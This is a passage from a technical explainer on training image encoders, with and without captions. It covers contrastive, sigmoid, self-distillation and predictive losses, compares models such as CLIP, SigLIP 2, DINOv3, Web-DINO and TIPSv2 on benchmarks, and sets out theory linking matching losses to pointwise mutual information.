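The model includes a bias because mismatches vastly outnumber true pairs. With a batch of 32,768 and no bias, a model with all similarities near zero would give every pair a 50% chance of belonging together. Each photo would then have a penalty of 0.69 for its true caption and about 22,700 for its 32,767 mismatches, and the first training steps would mostly correct that imbalance. Zhai and colleagues start t at 10 and b at −10, so that the model initially rates every pair as very unlikely. The penalty for each photo is then about 1.5 for all its mismatches and 10 for its true caption.

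At a similarity of −b/t, the probability of a match is 50%. If t were 100 and b were −25, a similarity of 0.30 would mean a 99% probability of a match and 0.20 a 99% probability of a mismatch, whatever the other captions in the batch were. In CLIP, the probabilities of the captions in a row sum to one, so each depends on the other captions.

Each chip can now work through the table block by block, and the same four chips fitted batches of 4,096 pairs with SigLIP's loss, compared with 2,048 with CLIP's. SigLIP's loss also did better at moderate batch sizes. It scored best with batches of about 32,000 pairs, while CLIP's loss needed about 98,000 to reach its own best score, which was no higher. Both did worse with batches of 307,000. In a separate experiment with a fixed, already trained image encoder, Zhai and colleagues tried batches of up to a million pairs and found only minor gains beyond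 32,000. These results contradicted a common belief that bigger batches would keep helping.

SigLIP's loss has the same flaw as CLIP's. Both treat every caption from elsewhere in the batch as wrong, but a batch of 32,000 web images will contain several wet dogs, and some of their captions will fit Biscuit as well as her own does. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is "noisy and imperfect". Jia and colleagues cut their batches from 16,384 to 2,048 pairs when they fine-tuned ALIGN on small datasets, because such overlaps are more likely there.

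### LeVLJEPA trains without mismatches

A method might avoid these problems with mismatched pairs by training only on true ones, but the simplest such objective has a useless solution. If the encoders are trained only to give a photo and its caption similar representations, they can reduce the loss to zero by outputting the same list of numbers for everything. Researchers call this collapse. CLIP's mismatched pairs prevent it, because identical outputs would leave the loss at the level of guessing.

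In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) describe a way to avoid collapse, in which a model gives every input nearly the same representation. They first minimised the squared distance between each photo's representation and its caption's, and the representations collapsed almost completely. They then added a penalty called SIGReg, which projects a batch's representations onto many random directions and tests whether the values along each direction follow a bell curve. Identical representations would fail that test. With the penalty, the representations spread out again but still did badly on classification.

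Their diagnosis is that the distance term pulls on both encoders at once, so the encoders settle on what a photo and its caption have in common. Captions are coarse, and little of the visual detail survives. They therefore gave each side a small extra network, called a predictor. One predictor guesses the caption's representation from the photo's, and the other guesses in the opposite direction:

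L_cross = (1/N) Σᵢ [ ‖hᵥ(vᵢ) − sg(uᵢ)‖² + ‖hₜ(uᵢ) − sg(vᵢ)‖² ]

Here vᵢ and uᵢ are the representations of photo i and caption i, and hᵥ and hₜ are the predictors. Stop-gradient (sg) means that training treats the target as fixed for that step and updates only the side making the prediction. The image encoder can now keep the wet fur and the colour of the sand, because the predictor can drop whatever the caption leaves out. The full loss adds a SIGReg penalty for each side.

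Kuhn and colleagues compared the three losses with the same image architecture, the same 92 million web pairs and the same number of training examples. For the last two columns below, they kept the image encoder fixed. In one test, a single linear layer assigned a category to each image patch, and the score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. In the other, a small connecting network fed the patches to a fixed language model, Qwen, which answered questions about the image.

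| Loss | Zero-shot ImageNet | Linear probe, ImageNet | Region overlap, ADE20K | Question answering, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's | 47.3% | 65.8% | 20.9% | 49.4% |
| SigLIP's | 50.8% | 66.3% | 19.2% | 47.7% |
| LeVLJEPA's | 42.5% | 65.4% | 23.2% | 54.1% |

LeVLJEPA is clearly worse at zero-shot classification, as one would expect, because that test involves telling right captions from wrong ones and LeVLJEPA was never trained on wrong ones. It is about level on the linear probe and better on the tests that use individual patches. Its lead in question answering is larger than it looks, because an image encoder with random parameters already scores 43.6% there. SigLIP's loss gave the best zero-shot classifier but the worst encoder for question answering, and ranking the three encoders by zero-shot accuracy gives the exact reverse of their order on question answering.

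The experiment is small by current standards. Its best zero-shot score is 50.8%, compared with about 85% for leading models, and Kuhn and colleagues leave open whether the advantage would hold at larger scale. They also tuned their own method on a smaller dataset but ran the CLIP and SigLIP versions with widely used settings.

The LeVLJEPA paper presents its method as the first to train both the image and text encoders from scratch without mismatched pairs. The earlier *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment* (2026) also avoided mismatched pairs, for medical images, but it used a fixed, pretrained text encoder, so only the image encoder could collapse.

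### The best image-text encoders in 2026

The strongest encoders of 2026 still use matching losses, usually with other training tasks added. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, keeps the pairwise loss and adds a caption-writing network, which the team discards after training. For the last fifth of training it also adds two image-only tasks, including predicting the features of hidden patches. Its data came from a collection of 10 billion images with text in 109 languages, and training used 40 billion examples, counting repeats. With encoders and images of the same size, CLIP scored 68.3% on zero-shot ImageNet classification, SigLIP 76.2% and SigLIP 2 78.2%.

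In April 2026, Cao, Chen and colleagues compared the largest available versions of several models in *TIPSv2*. The table includes their own model, also from Google DeepMind, along with SigLIP 2, Meta's Perception Encoder and the original CLIP. The last two columns show how often each model ranked the right photo first for a COCO caption, and the right caption first for a photo.

| Encoder | Zero-shot ImageNet | Caption to photo | Photo to caption |
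|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 75.5% | 36.5% | 56.3% |
| TIPSv2 | 80.7% | 60.7% | 75.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.0% | 56.1% | 72.8% |
| Perception Encoder | 85.4% | 58.1% | 75.4% |

CLIP's figure is slightly below 76.2% because this version takes smaller images. The 0.4-point gap between the two leaders means little because many of ImageNet's test labels are wrong.

TIPSv2 is last among the three newer models on ImageNet but first on COCO, even though Perception Encoder has 56% more parameters and processed 47 times as many image-text pairs. One probable reason is better text. Besides the alt text, Cao and colleagues used captions that two other models had written for each image, an example of the growing share of model-written text in such training sets. A random mixture of long and short captions worked better than long, detailed ones alone. Cao and colleagues explain that a very detailed caption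 makes the matching task too easy, because almost any detail is enough to single out the photo.

*Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that training a network only to match images with text can produce features good enough for finding objects and estimating depth. However, the best features for these uses are in the network's middle layers, not at its output, where the matching loss applies.

Most people now use these encoders through chatbots that accept images, where the image encoder passes its patches to a language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 encoders in this role, connecting each one to three small language models and averaging the scores over 11 benchmarks. SigLIP 2 came first with two of the language models, and MetaCLIP 2, a CLIP-style encoder from Meta, came first with the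 third. With Qwen2.5 as the language model, the best SigLIP 2 encoder averaged 55.0 and the original CLIP averaged 49.8.

Much of that gap comes from image resolution. A SigLIP 2 encoder of CLIP's size class averaged 50.8 on images 256 pixels across, one point better than CLIP at 224 pixels. The same encoder reached 53.0 at 384 pixels and 54.5 at 512. Yang and colleagues also found that a linear probe on ImageNet predicted the ranking of encoders only moderately well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

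Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, ask whether a language model that takes images as input needs a separately trained image encoder. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model together with an image encoder that started from random values, and compared it with versions whose encoder was first pretrained with CLIP-style matching, caption-writing or image-only training. Every version used the same total computation. The encoder that started from random values did as well as the pretrained ones, and spending 60% of the computation on pretraining made the results clearly worse. Longer pretraining raised ImageNet accuracy but not the scores for answering questions about images, even when the comparison didn't count the computation used for pretraining.

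In this set-up the model learns only by predicting text, word by word, after taking in the image. OpenAI gave up a similar approach in 2021 as too slow. The difference may lie in the text, because Brown and colleagues trained on captions that a vision-language model had written from the pictures. Such captions describe what is visible, so their words are much easier to predict from the image than those of a caption like "Biscuit after her first swim".

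## Can a model learn as much from images alone?

Many pictures have no text beside them, and a caption leaves out most of what a photo shows. For several years, encoders trained on images alone did well at outlining objects and estimating depth. But when researchers connected them to a language model and asked questions about images, they did worse than CLIP-style encoders, which learn from captioned images. They had also trained on much less data, so it was unclear how much of the gap came from the missing captions. Controlled experiments since 2025 suggest that captions explain only part of it.

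### Contrasting two views of one photo

Contrastive image-only training uses a loss like CLIP's but makes both halves of each pair from one photo. In SimCLR, a widely used method from 2020, a program makes two augmented views of every photo in the batch by cropping, flipping and blurring it and changing its colours. One view of Biscuit might show her head in bluish light, and the other her back in grey. The loss for a view is

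ℓ = −log [ exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₙ exp(cos(z, zₙ)/τ) ]

where z is the view's representation, z⁺ is the representation of the other view of the same photo, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. A batch of 4,096 photos gives 8,192 views, so each view has one right partner and 8,190 wrong ones.

As in CLIP, the wrong partners prevent collapse, in which every image gets the same representation. If all the outputs were identical, the right partner would get a probability of 1 in 8,191, no better than guessing, and the loss would be about 9.0.

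The choice of augmentations matters a great deal. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, found that SimCLR's performance fell by 50% when resizing and cropping were the only augmentations. This is probably because two crops of one photo have similar colours, so an encoder can match them without recognising what they show.

A milder form of collapse can happen even when training includes wrong partners. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025), a survey, describes "dimensional collapse", in which the numbers in a representation largely repeat each other. The usual remedy is to put a small extra network between the encoder and the loss function and discard it after training. Much of the information is then lost in the extra network, so the encoder keeps more detail.

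### A student and its own slow average

Contrastive training counts every other photo in the batch as a wrong answer, even if it shows the same subject. Self-distillation needs no wrong answers because it trains one copy of the encoder, the student, to reproduce the output of another copy, the teacher, for a different crop of the same photo.

In DINO, published in 2021, a program cuts two large crops and several small ones from each photo. The student processes all of them and the teacher only the large ones. Each copy ends in a layer with K outputs, which become probabilities through the same calculation as CLIP's similarities. The K outputs work like categories that have no names. The loss is

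L = −Σₓ Σₓ′ Σₖ Pₜ(x)ₖ log Pₛ(x′)ₖ

where Pₜ and Pₛ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, x runs over the two large crops, and x′ runs over all the other crops. With eight small crops, this makes 18 comparisons per photo. Many of them ask the student to give a small patch of wet fur the same answer as the teacher gives the whole beach scene.

The loss affects the teacher only through the student. After each step, the teacher's parameters θₜ become λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ, a slowly moving average of the student's parameters θₛ. If λ is 0.999, the teacher moves a thousandth of the way towards the student at each step.

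This loss allows collapse, because a student and teacher that gave the same output for every image would agree perfectly. DINO prevents this by changing the teacher's outputs in two ways. The first, centring, subtracts their running average. Suppose K is 3 and every image produces the outputs 4, 0 and 0. The running average is then also 4, 0 and 0, and subtracting it leaves three zeros. The teacher's target becomes one third for each output, so the loss penalises the student for always favouring the first.

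Centring alone would allow another collapse, in which every image gets a probability of one third for every output. DINO therefore also sharpens the teacher's outputs by dividing them by a very low temperature, which turns small differences between images into clear choices that the student has to match. If the centred outputs are 0.1, 0 and −0.1, a temperature of 0.1 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, while 0.04 gives 92%, 8% and under 1%.

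BYOL, a method from the year before, prevents collapse with a predictor like LeVLJEPA's, but only on the student's side. Scardecchia reports that this works as long as training does not adjust the teacher directly.

### Filling in hidden patches

DINO still depends on hand-chosen augmentations. A masked autoencoder needs little more than masking. Most of a photo's patches, typically 75%, are hidden, the encoder processes the rest, and a second network rebuilds the missing pixels. Collapse doesn't solve this task, because the targets are real pixels that training cannot change. If every photo had the same representation, the second network would have to make the same guess for Biscuit's muzzle and a lorry's wheel.

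This method's weakness is that it also penalises the model for missing details nobody could predict, such as the position of each hair on a hidden muzzle. Scardecchia writes that reconstruction methods tend to learn less about what a picture means and usually need fine-tuning to compete with methods like DINO.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the representation of the hidden patches instead of their pixels. One encoder processes the visible patches, and a predictor uses the result to estimate a teacher encoder's output for the hidden ones. The teacher's output can leave out details such as the position of each hair, so the predictor doesn't have to reproduce them. But the targets again come from a network, so collapse is possible, and JEPA avoids it as BYOL does, with a predictor on one side and a slowly updated teacher on the other.

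Results for JEPA are mixed. Siméoni and colleagues say it learns more powerful, higher-level features than pixel reconstruction does. But Fan, Tong and colleagues tested released versions of both in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) and found that the masked autoencoder, which reconstructs pixels, scored 76.6% on an ImageNet linear probe, while the image JEPA scored 68.8%. When connected to a language model, the two models answered questions about equally well. The comparison is uneven because the masked autoencoder had trained on about twice as many examples, all from the ImageNet benchmark.

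### The three losses of DINOv3

DINOv3 combines self-distillation with hidden patches. It has 6.7 billion parameters, about six times as many as its predecessor DINOv2. Like other vision transformers of this kind, it produces one representation for each patch and one summary representation for the whole image. Its loss for the main phase of training is

L = L_DINO + L_iBOT + 0.1 · L_KoLeo

L_DINO is the loss described above, applied to the summary representation. L_iBOT applies the same idea to patches. The student receives a photo with some patches hidden, and its output for each hidden patch has to match the teacher's output for that patch in the complete photo:

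L_iBOT = −Σᵢ mᵢ Pₜ(I)ᵢ · log Pₛ(I′)ᵢ

Here, I is the complete photo, I′ is the photo with patches hidden, and mᵢ is 1 for a hidden patch and 0 for a visible one. This is close to JEPA, except that it compares probabilities over unnamed categories. L_KoLeo counters collapse directly by pushing the representations in a batch to spread out evenly.

The team also replaced DINO's centring with a procedure that balances how a batch's images are distributed across the outputs. They trained the model for a million steps of 4,096 images each, or about 4 billion images counting repeats. Most of the training used a selected set of 1.7 billion pictures from public Instagram posts.

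### Why the patch features decayed

Siméoni and colleagues tested the encoder at intervals during training. Its accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but its dense features, the representations of single patches, improved for about 200,000 steps and then got worse. The team scored these features by how well the regions a linear layer predicted from them overlapped the correct ones. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the score eventually fell below its early level.

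To find out why, the team picked one patch in a photo and mapped how similar every other patch was to it. At 200,000 training steps, the similar patches formed a clean region. By 600,000 steps, many irrelevant patches also scored high. Over the same period, the patch representations grew more similar to the summary representation, so a patch of sand carried more information about the whole beach scene and less about the sand. The team concluded that the whole-image loss had come to dominate the patch loss.

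Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the model as a reference:

L_Gram = ‖ X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ ‖²_F

Each row of X_S is the student's representation of one patch of an image, scaled to length 1. X_G holds the earlier model's representations of the same patches in the same form. Multiplying each matrix by its own transpose gives a table of the cosine similarity between every pair of patches. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables.

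Suppose a photo has two patches of fur and one of sand, and each fur patch's similarity with the sand rises from 0.2 in the early model to 0.6 later in training. Each of the two fur–sand pairs appears twice in the table, so the loss is 4 × 0.4², or 0.64. The loss compares only similarities, so the representations can keep changing as long as fur stays distinct from sand.

The team switched this loss on after a million steps, and the dense features recovered within 10,000 more. On ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with every region outlined, the overlap score of a linear layer rose from 50.3% to 53.6%. It reached 55.7% when the team ran the earlier model on images at twice the resolution and shrank its features back to size. ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. An earlier model from step 100,000 worked as well as one from step 200,000, but one from step 1,000,000 made the results worse because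 its patch features had already decayed. The loss uses no labels, but the team relied on labelled benchmarks to discover the decay.

### What DINOv3 can do with a frozen encoder

The table compares DINOv3 with two image-text encoders, using figures from the DINOv3 team. The team kept each encoder fixed in every test. They trained only a linear layer for the first three columns, and for the last they ranked photos by similarity to find other pictures of the same Oxford landmark.

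| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Region overlap, ADE20K | Depth error, NYUv2 | Landmark search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 55.9% | 0.309 | 60.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 42.7% | 0.494 | 25.1% |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 38.9% | 0.590 | 32.7% |

The image-text encoders are slightly better at naming the main object, but DINOv3 is far better at the other three tasks. Many different landmarks share a caption such as "old building in Oxford", so training on captions does little to teach an encoder to tell them apart. DINOv3's size does not explain the gap in outlining, because a 300-million-parameter student trained to imitate the large model scored 54.9% on ADE20K, compared with 43.6% for a SigLIP 2 encoder of the same size.

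With larger networks on top, the frozen encoder matched the best specialised systems of the time. On COCO object detection it scored 66.1 mAP (mean average precision, which rewards finding every object and drawing its box accurately), against 66.0 for the best earlier system, which had fine-tuned its encoder. On ADE20K, DINOv3 reached an overlap of 63.0%, level with the best fine-tuned system. DINOv3's scores on both tests come from averaging its predictions over several image sizes, and without that they are 65.6 mAP and 62.6%. On a version of the COCO test with unusual images, such as drawings, its lead was larger, at 66.4 to 64.0.

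These scores still depend on many labels. The encoder learned without any, but the team trained the 100-million-parameter detector on two datasets of hand-drawn boxes and the 927-million-parameter network for ADE20K on three datasets with region labels.

### The same two billion images, with and without captions

DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 were trained on different images, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of captions. Fan and colleagues removed that difference by training image-only models and CLIP models on the same 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, a collection of image-text pairs that Meta built by following CLIP's recipe. The CLIP models also used the captions. The image-only models, called Web-DINO, used DINOv2's method unchanged. Both kinds ranged from 1 to 7 billion parameters and took images 224 pixels across.

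To test an encoder, the researchers froze it and connected it to Llama-3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the connection and the language model, then measured accuracy on 16 question-answering benchmarks in four groups: general questions, questions that need outside knowledge, reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" questions, such as those about the positions of objects.

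Web-DINO's average score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the model doubled in size. CLIP's scores mostly stopped improving after 3 billion parameters, and Web-DINO was ahead on average from 5 billion upwards. The team then kept the size at 7 billion parameters and increased the number of training images from 1 to 8 billion, counting repeats. Scores in three of the groups levelled off by 4 billion images at the latest, while scores for reading text and charts kept improving and caught up with CLIP's. Web-DINO models trained only on ImageNet did not improve with size, so the larger models needed more varied data.

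The next table sets the largest Web-DINO model beside released encoders at the same image size.

| Encoder | Training examples | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO | 8 billion | 74.5 | 48.0 | 39.4 | 59.1 | 55.2 |
| MetaCLIP | 12.8 billion | 75.5 | 48.2 | 37.3 | 58.4 | 54.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 45 billion | 74.4 | 50.7 | 42.1 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

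The three models score nearly the same, although Web-DINO trained without text. But this SigLIP 2 encoder has only 400 million parameters, and Web-DINO averaged 1.1 points less with about 17 times as many. The DINOv3 team also tested Web-DINO's patch features on ADE20K segmentation and measured an overlap of 42.7%, the same as SigLIP 2's and 13 points below DINOv3's.

### Teaching a model to read by choosing its images

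At 2 billion parameters, CLIP still led Web-DINO by 2.2 points on average, almost entirely because it was better at reading text and charts. Fan and colleagues suspected that an encoder could learn to read from the writing in web images if it saw enough of these images. They used SmolVLM2, a small vision-language model, to find images containing any text (50.3% of the collection) and images of charts, tables or documents (1.3%). They then trained new 2-billion-parameter models on each selection, using 2 billion training examples each time.

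| Model and training images | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 72.2 | 48.8 | 36.1 | 55.0 | 53.0 |
| Web-DINO, all images | 72.8 | 47.1 | 26.8 | 56.4 | 50.8 |
| Web-DINO, images with any text | 73.0 | 51.7 | 33.2 | 55.6 | 53.4 |
| Web-DINO, charts and documents | 70.7 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 56.2 | 53.7 |

The 1.3% selection contains about 26 million images, each used about 77 times. Training on them raised the score for text and charts from 26.8 to 40.4, above CLIP's 36.1, but lowered the score on general questions by 2.1 points. Most of the advantage over CLIP came from charts, where the model scored 47.5 and CLIP scored 32.8. CLIP still scored higher on a benchmark of reading text in many settings, with 32.9 against 29.4.

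The result shows that an encoder can learn to read charts without captions, but the training still depended on language, because the model that selected the images had learned what counts as a chart from text people wrote. The CLIP model in this comparison trained on the full collection, and it might also have improved if trained on charts and documents.

An image-only model may also learn something about what written words mean. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed each of about 1,500 words and names on 96 background photos. For each photo, they took the difference between the encoder's output with the word and its output with a scrambled patch in the word's place. They averaged each word's differences over the 96 photos and checked which words' averages were closest together.

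In the two largest DINOv3 models, the capital was among the ten words nearest to the country's name for 60% of countries. The figure was 55% for a small CLIP model and almost zero for DINOv2 and a 1-billion-parameter Web-DINO. The large DINOv3 models were weak on synonyms. In the largest, a word's synonym was among the ten nearest words in 10% of cases, compared with 20% for CLIP and about 70% for models trained on text.

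Gjølbye and colleagues leave open where this knowledge comes from. "Berlin" may appear in photos with German flags and street signs, or people may have posted images in which the words "Berlin" and "Germany" appear together. In the second case, the model would have learned from text in the form of pixels.

### What a caption is worth at small scale

Captions helped more in smaller experiments. Liu and colleagues trained their matched CLIP and DINO models for 20 passes over the same 10 million web images. With a linear probe, DINO scored 66.4% on ImageNet and CLIP 65.8%, but CLIP was better at identifying car models (74.7% to 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% to 43.0%). People who post a picture of a car often write which car it is, so captions draw attention to differences between similar cars that may be little more than a badge. Captions didn't help with every fine distinction, though, since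 DINO was slightly better on flower species (80.7% to 78.7%).

When connected to a language model, CLIP and the image-only encoder did about equally well on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts. CLIP did better on two benchmarks of reading text in images, scoring 47.5% against 40.0%. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's, or its text encoder with a ready-made language model, did not improve the results, so having captions mattered more than how the training used them.

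Santurkar and colleagues tested when captions help. They matched CLIP and SimCLR as closely as they could, using the same image network, images and augmentations, and averaged linear-probe accuracy over 12 classification tasks. They first trained both on COCO, whose captions were commissioned. SimCLR averaged 56.0% and CLIP 57.5%. CLIP reached 61.3% when each training step used one of a photo's five captions, chosen at random. One caption of a surfing photo might mention the wave and another the surfer, so a model trained on all five is less tied to one person's choice of words.

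Captions taken from the web helped only in large collections. CLIP fell behind SimCLR below about 200,000 images on Conceptual Captions, which has cleaned alt text, and below about 500,000 on Flickr photos with their original titles. One image-caption pair from COCO was as useful as about two from Conceptual Captions or five from Flickr. The difference came from the text, since CLIP did as well as it had on COCO when the researchers replaced the web captions with ones written by a captioning model.

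In these experiments SimCLR gained little from extra images beyond a certain point, and Santurkar and colleagues inferred that a caption can help a model more than any number of extra images. Fan and colleagues' results contradict this at a larger scale. Santurkar and colleagues used a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, and at most 2 million images. Fan and colleagues' smallest models were about 40 times as large, and scores kept rising with model size. The earlier finding probably reflects the limits of what a small network can learn from images alone.

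### Training on both signals

Captions and augmented views teach different things, so researchers have tried to use both. In *SLIP*, Mu, Kirillov and colleagues (2021) added SimCLR's loss to CLIP's and trained on 15 million Flickr photos with their text. With a mid-sized vision transformer, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 66.5% for CLIP alone, 64.0% for SimCLR alone and 72.1% for the combination. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 37.6% with CLIP to 42.8% with SLIP. After fine-tuning, SLIP scored 82.6%, SimCLR 82.5% and CLIP 80.5%, so the captions added almost nothing in that test. SLIP also processes three versions of every image, which takes more memory and time.

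The two losses can interfere with each other. Colour changes help image-only training, but a photo of Biscuit turned grey no longer matches a caption that mentions a brown dog. Tschannen and colleagues avoided this in SigLIP 2 by using the original photo for the caption losses and extra augmented views for the image-only ones. A student model learns to match a teacher's output for the full photo from eight small crops, and to predict the teacher's features for the half of the patches that are hidden. In Fan and colleagues' tests, SigLIP 2 reached an overlap of 41.1% on ADE20K, compared with 36.5% for the first SigLIP, though the two models also differed in other ways.

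TIPSv2 is another hybrid, which adds CLIP's loss to L_DINO and L_iBOT and changes the patch loss. Cao and colleagues noticed that L_iBOT doesn't penalise visible patches, so their representations can take any form that helps to predict the hidden ones. Their version, iBOT++, drops the factor mᵢ, so the student has to match the teacher on every patch. They tested both versions by adding each to plain CLIP. In the last column, each patch gets the category whose name has the closest text representation.

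| Training loss | Region overlap, ADE20K | Depth error | Photo to caption, COCO | Overlap when naming patches from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.7% | 0.571 | 52.2% | 4.3% |
| CLIP + iBOT | 41.3% | 0.458 | 55.7% | 8.0% |
| CLIP + iBOT++ | 42.8% | 0.434 | 58.1% | 22.9% |

The image-only loss improved the patch features, as expected, and it also helped the model match photos with captions.

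The caption loss in turn keeps the encoder from collapsing, so Cao and colleagues dropped the slowly moving copy of the encoder and kept a copy only of the small network at its end. This cut the parameters in training by 42% for one model size. Removing the last copy as well made training unstable, so the caption loss protects the encoder but not the layers after it.

### What captions add and what scale makes up for

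Captions most clearly add a link between images and words, which zero-shot classification requires. The DINOv3 team added this link afterwards by training a text encoder to match the finished image encoder. Cao and colleagues compared the result with a TIPSv2 model of the same size. DINOv3 scored higher on zero-shot ImageNet, with 82.3% to TIPSv2's 79.7%, but it ranked the right photo first for a COCO caption only 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for TIPSv2. Adding text late seems to be enough for naming the main object in a photo, but less effective for finding the one photo that fits a whole sentence. TIPSv2 also benefited from captions written by other models, so the timing may not explain the whole difference.

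Captions also make training more efficient because they describe distinctions that people care about. In the small models, they helped most with recognising types of car, bird species and text in images, and large image-only models have since closed much of that gap. On a test of 10,000 plant and animal species, for example, DINOv3 scored 89.8% with a linear probe, and the best image-text encoder scored 87.0%. Web-DINO caught up on reading text only when it had billions of parameters and training images, or when it was trained on images that another model had selected for their charts and documents. At higher resolution it still trailed slightly, averaging 59.9 on images 518 pixels across, while the much smaller SigLIP 2 reached 62.0 at 384 pixels.

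## Why does training without labels produce useful representations?

The training losses of CLIP and DINOv3 contain no object categories, yet a linear classifier on either model's features correctly identifies the main object in an ImageNet photo at least about 85% of the time. The simplest explanation is that photos and text on the web repeat the same associations millions of times, and training picks up these repeated patterns. Several groups have proved theorems based on this idea. The proofs require training pairs to overlap enough to link one photo of a dog to another, but web data has less of this overlap than they assume.

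### Many weak labels in one caption

A class label identifies one thing about a photo, while a caption gives clues about several. In "Biscuit after her first swim", the word "swim" suggests water and wet fur, and the name "Biscuit" suggests a pet. Matching a photo to its caption also requires finer distinctions than assigning it a class. Picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes about 10 yes-or-no answers, while picking the right caption from a CLIP batch of 32,768 takes 15.

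Random omissions in captions matter less as the collection grows. Suppose the word "dog" appears in 5% of the captions of dog photos and in 0.1% of all others. Among 10,000 dog photos, about 500 captions will contain it, give or take 22. Among 10,000 other photos, about 10 will, give or take 3. The difference is clear even though 95% of the dog captions lack the word. The expected gap between the two counts grows in proportion to the number of image-caption pairs, while the random error grows only with the square root of that number, so a larger dataset could make up for the noise in ALIGN's alt text.

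Training on more captions doesn't average out their errors when those errors are not independent. If an online shop that sells shoes and mugs puts its own name in the alt text of every picture, a million of its pictures will strengthen a spurious link between the two products. More captions also can't provide information that people systematically leave out, such as the colour of the grass.

### What the matching loss estimates

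The matching loss has a best possible answer, which follows from Bayes' rule. A batch contains the true caption of photo x and N − 1 captions that belong to other photos. Caption yⱼ is a strong candidate if it often accompanies this photo, and a weaker one if it turns up everywhere. Someone who knew all the frequencies on the web would therefore calculate

P(yⱼ is the true caption) = r(x, yⱼ) / Σₖ r(x, yₖ), with r(x, y) = p(y | x) / p(y) = p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))

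CLIP's formula for the same probability has exp(s/τ) in place of r, where s is the cosine similarity and τ the temperature. The loss is lowest when the two agree, so the best score is

s(x, y)/τ = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] + constant

If the loss covered only the rows of the table, the constant could differ from photo to photo, because adding the same amount to every entry in a row doesn't change that row's probabilities. Since the loss also covers the columns, the constant must be the same for the whole table.

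The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. It is zero if a photo and a caption occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derive the same result for contrastive learning on observations that occur close together in time. The best score under SigLIP's yes-or-no loss is also the pointwise mutual information, minus a known constant, log(N − 1), where N is the batch size. For a batch of 32,768, this constant is 10.4, close to the 10 that SigLIP's bias subtracts at the start of training.

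A small example shows how categories come out of such counts. Suppose 100 posts contain only two photos and two captions.

| | "Good boy" | "On the road" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 40 posts | 10 posts |
| Photo of a lorry | 10 posts | 40 posts |

Each photo and each caption appears in 50 posts, so by chance each photo-caption pair would appear in 25. The dog photo appears with "Good boy" in 40 posts, 1.6 times the chance level, and with "On the road" in 10, 0.4 times the chance level. The natural logs of these ratios give scores of 0.47 and −0.92. At a temperature of 0.07, the two cosine similarities have to differ by about 0.10 to produce these scores. The mismatched captions, which make up a fifth of the dog photo's posts, narrow this difference, but the photo still scores higher with "Good boy".

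Suppose the data also includes a photo of another dog, posted just 20 times, 16 of them with "Good boy". Each caption gets the same score with both dog photos, because the ratio doesn't depend on how often people post a photo. An encoder can reproduce these scores by giving the two dog photos the same representation, even though neither caption contains the word "dog". Any linear classifier that separates one dog from the lorry then also separates the other.

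On the web, most photos appear once with one caption, so nearly the whole table of photo-caption pairs is empty. The encoder has to fill it in with only several hundred numbers per photo. These are far too few to store a separate entry for every pair, so it has to keep the broad patterns. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) gives an exact form of this for one multimodal contrastive loss, assuming that all images are equally common and all texts are equally common. Minimising the loss is then the same as minimising ‖P − FGᵀ‖², where P is the table of pair probabilities and the rows of F and G are the image and text representations. Only the product FGᵀ has to fit P, so the photos can all lie in one region and the captions in another. Trained models do show such a separation, called the modality gap.

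Huh and colleagues tested this idea on colours. They computed the pointwise mutual information of colours that occur together in CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, and used it to map the colours. The map roughly matched how people perceive colour similarity, and so did maps of colour words from language models trained only on text.

### Proofs that categories emerge

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, gave an early guarantee. In their model, each matching pair comes from a hidden class: nature picks "dog", then draws two dog photos independently. The wrong partner is a photo from a freshly drawn class. They test the encoder with a simple classifier that compares a new photo with the average representation of each of two classes, and prove that, averaged over pairs of classes,

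classification loss ≤ (contrastive loss − q) / (1 − q) + a term that shrinks as the number of pairs grows

where q is the probability that two randomly drawn classes are the same. The central step is short. In the contrastive loss, one random dog photo stands in for the whole class, and replacing it with the average of all dog photos can only lower the loss.

When there are few classes, q is large and the guarantee weakens, because a dog photo's "wrong" partner is often another dog. This is called class collision. With 1,000 equally common classes and CLIP's batch size, each photo would have about 33 "wrong" partners from its own class. Arora and colleagues show that too many wrong partners can do harm, and they construct a case in which a network trained contrastively learns a much worse representation than the best one it could learn.

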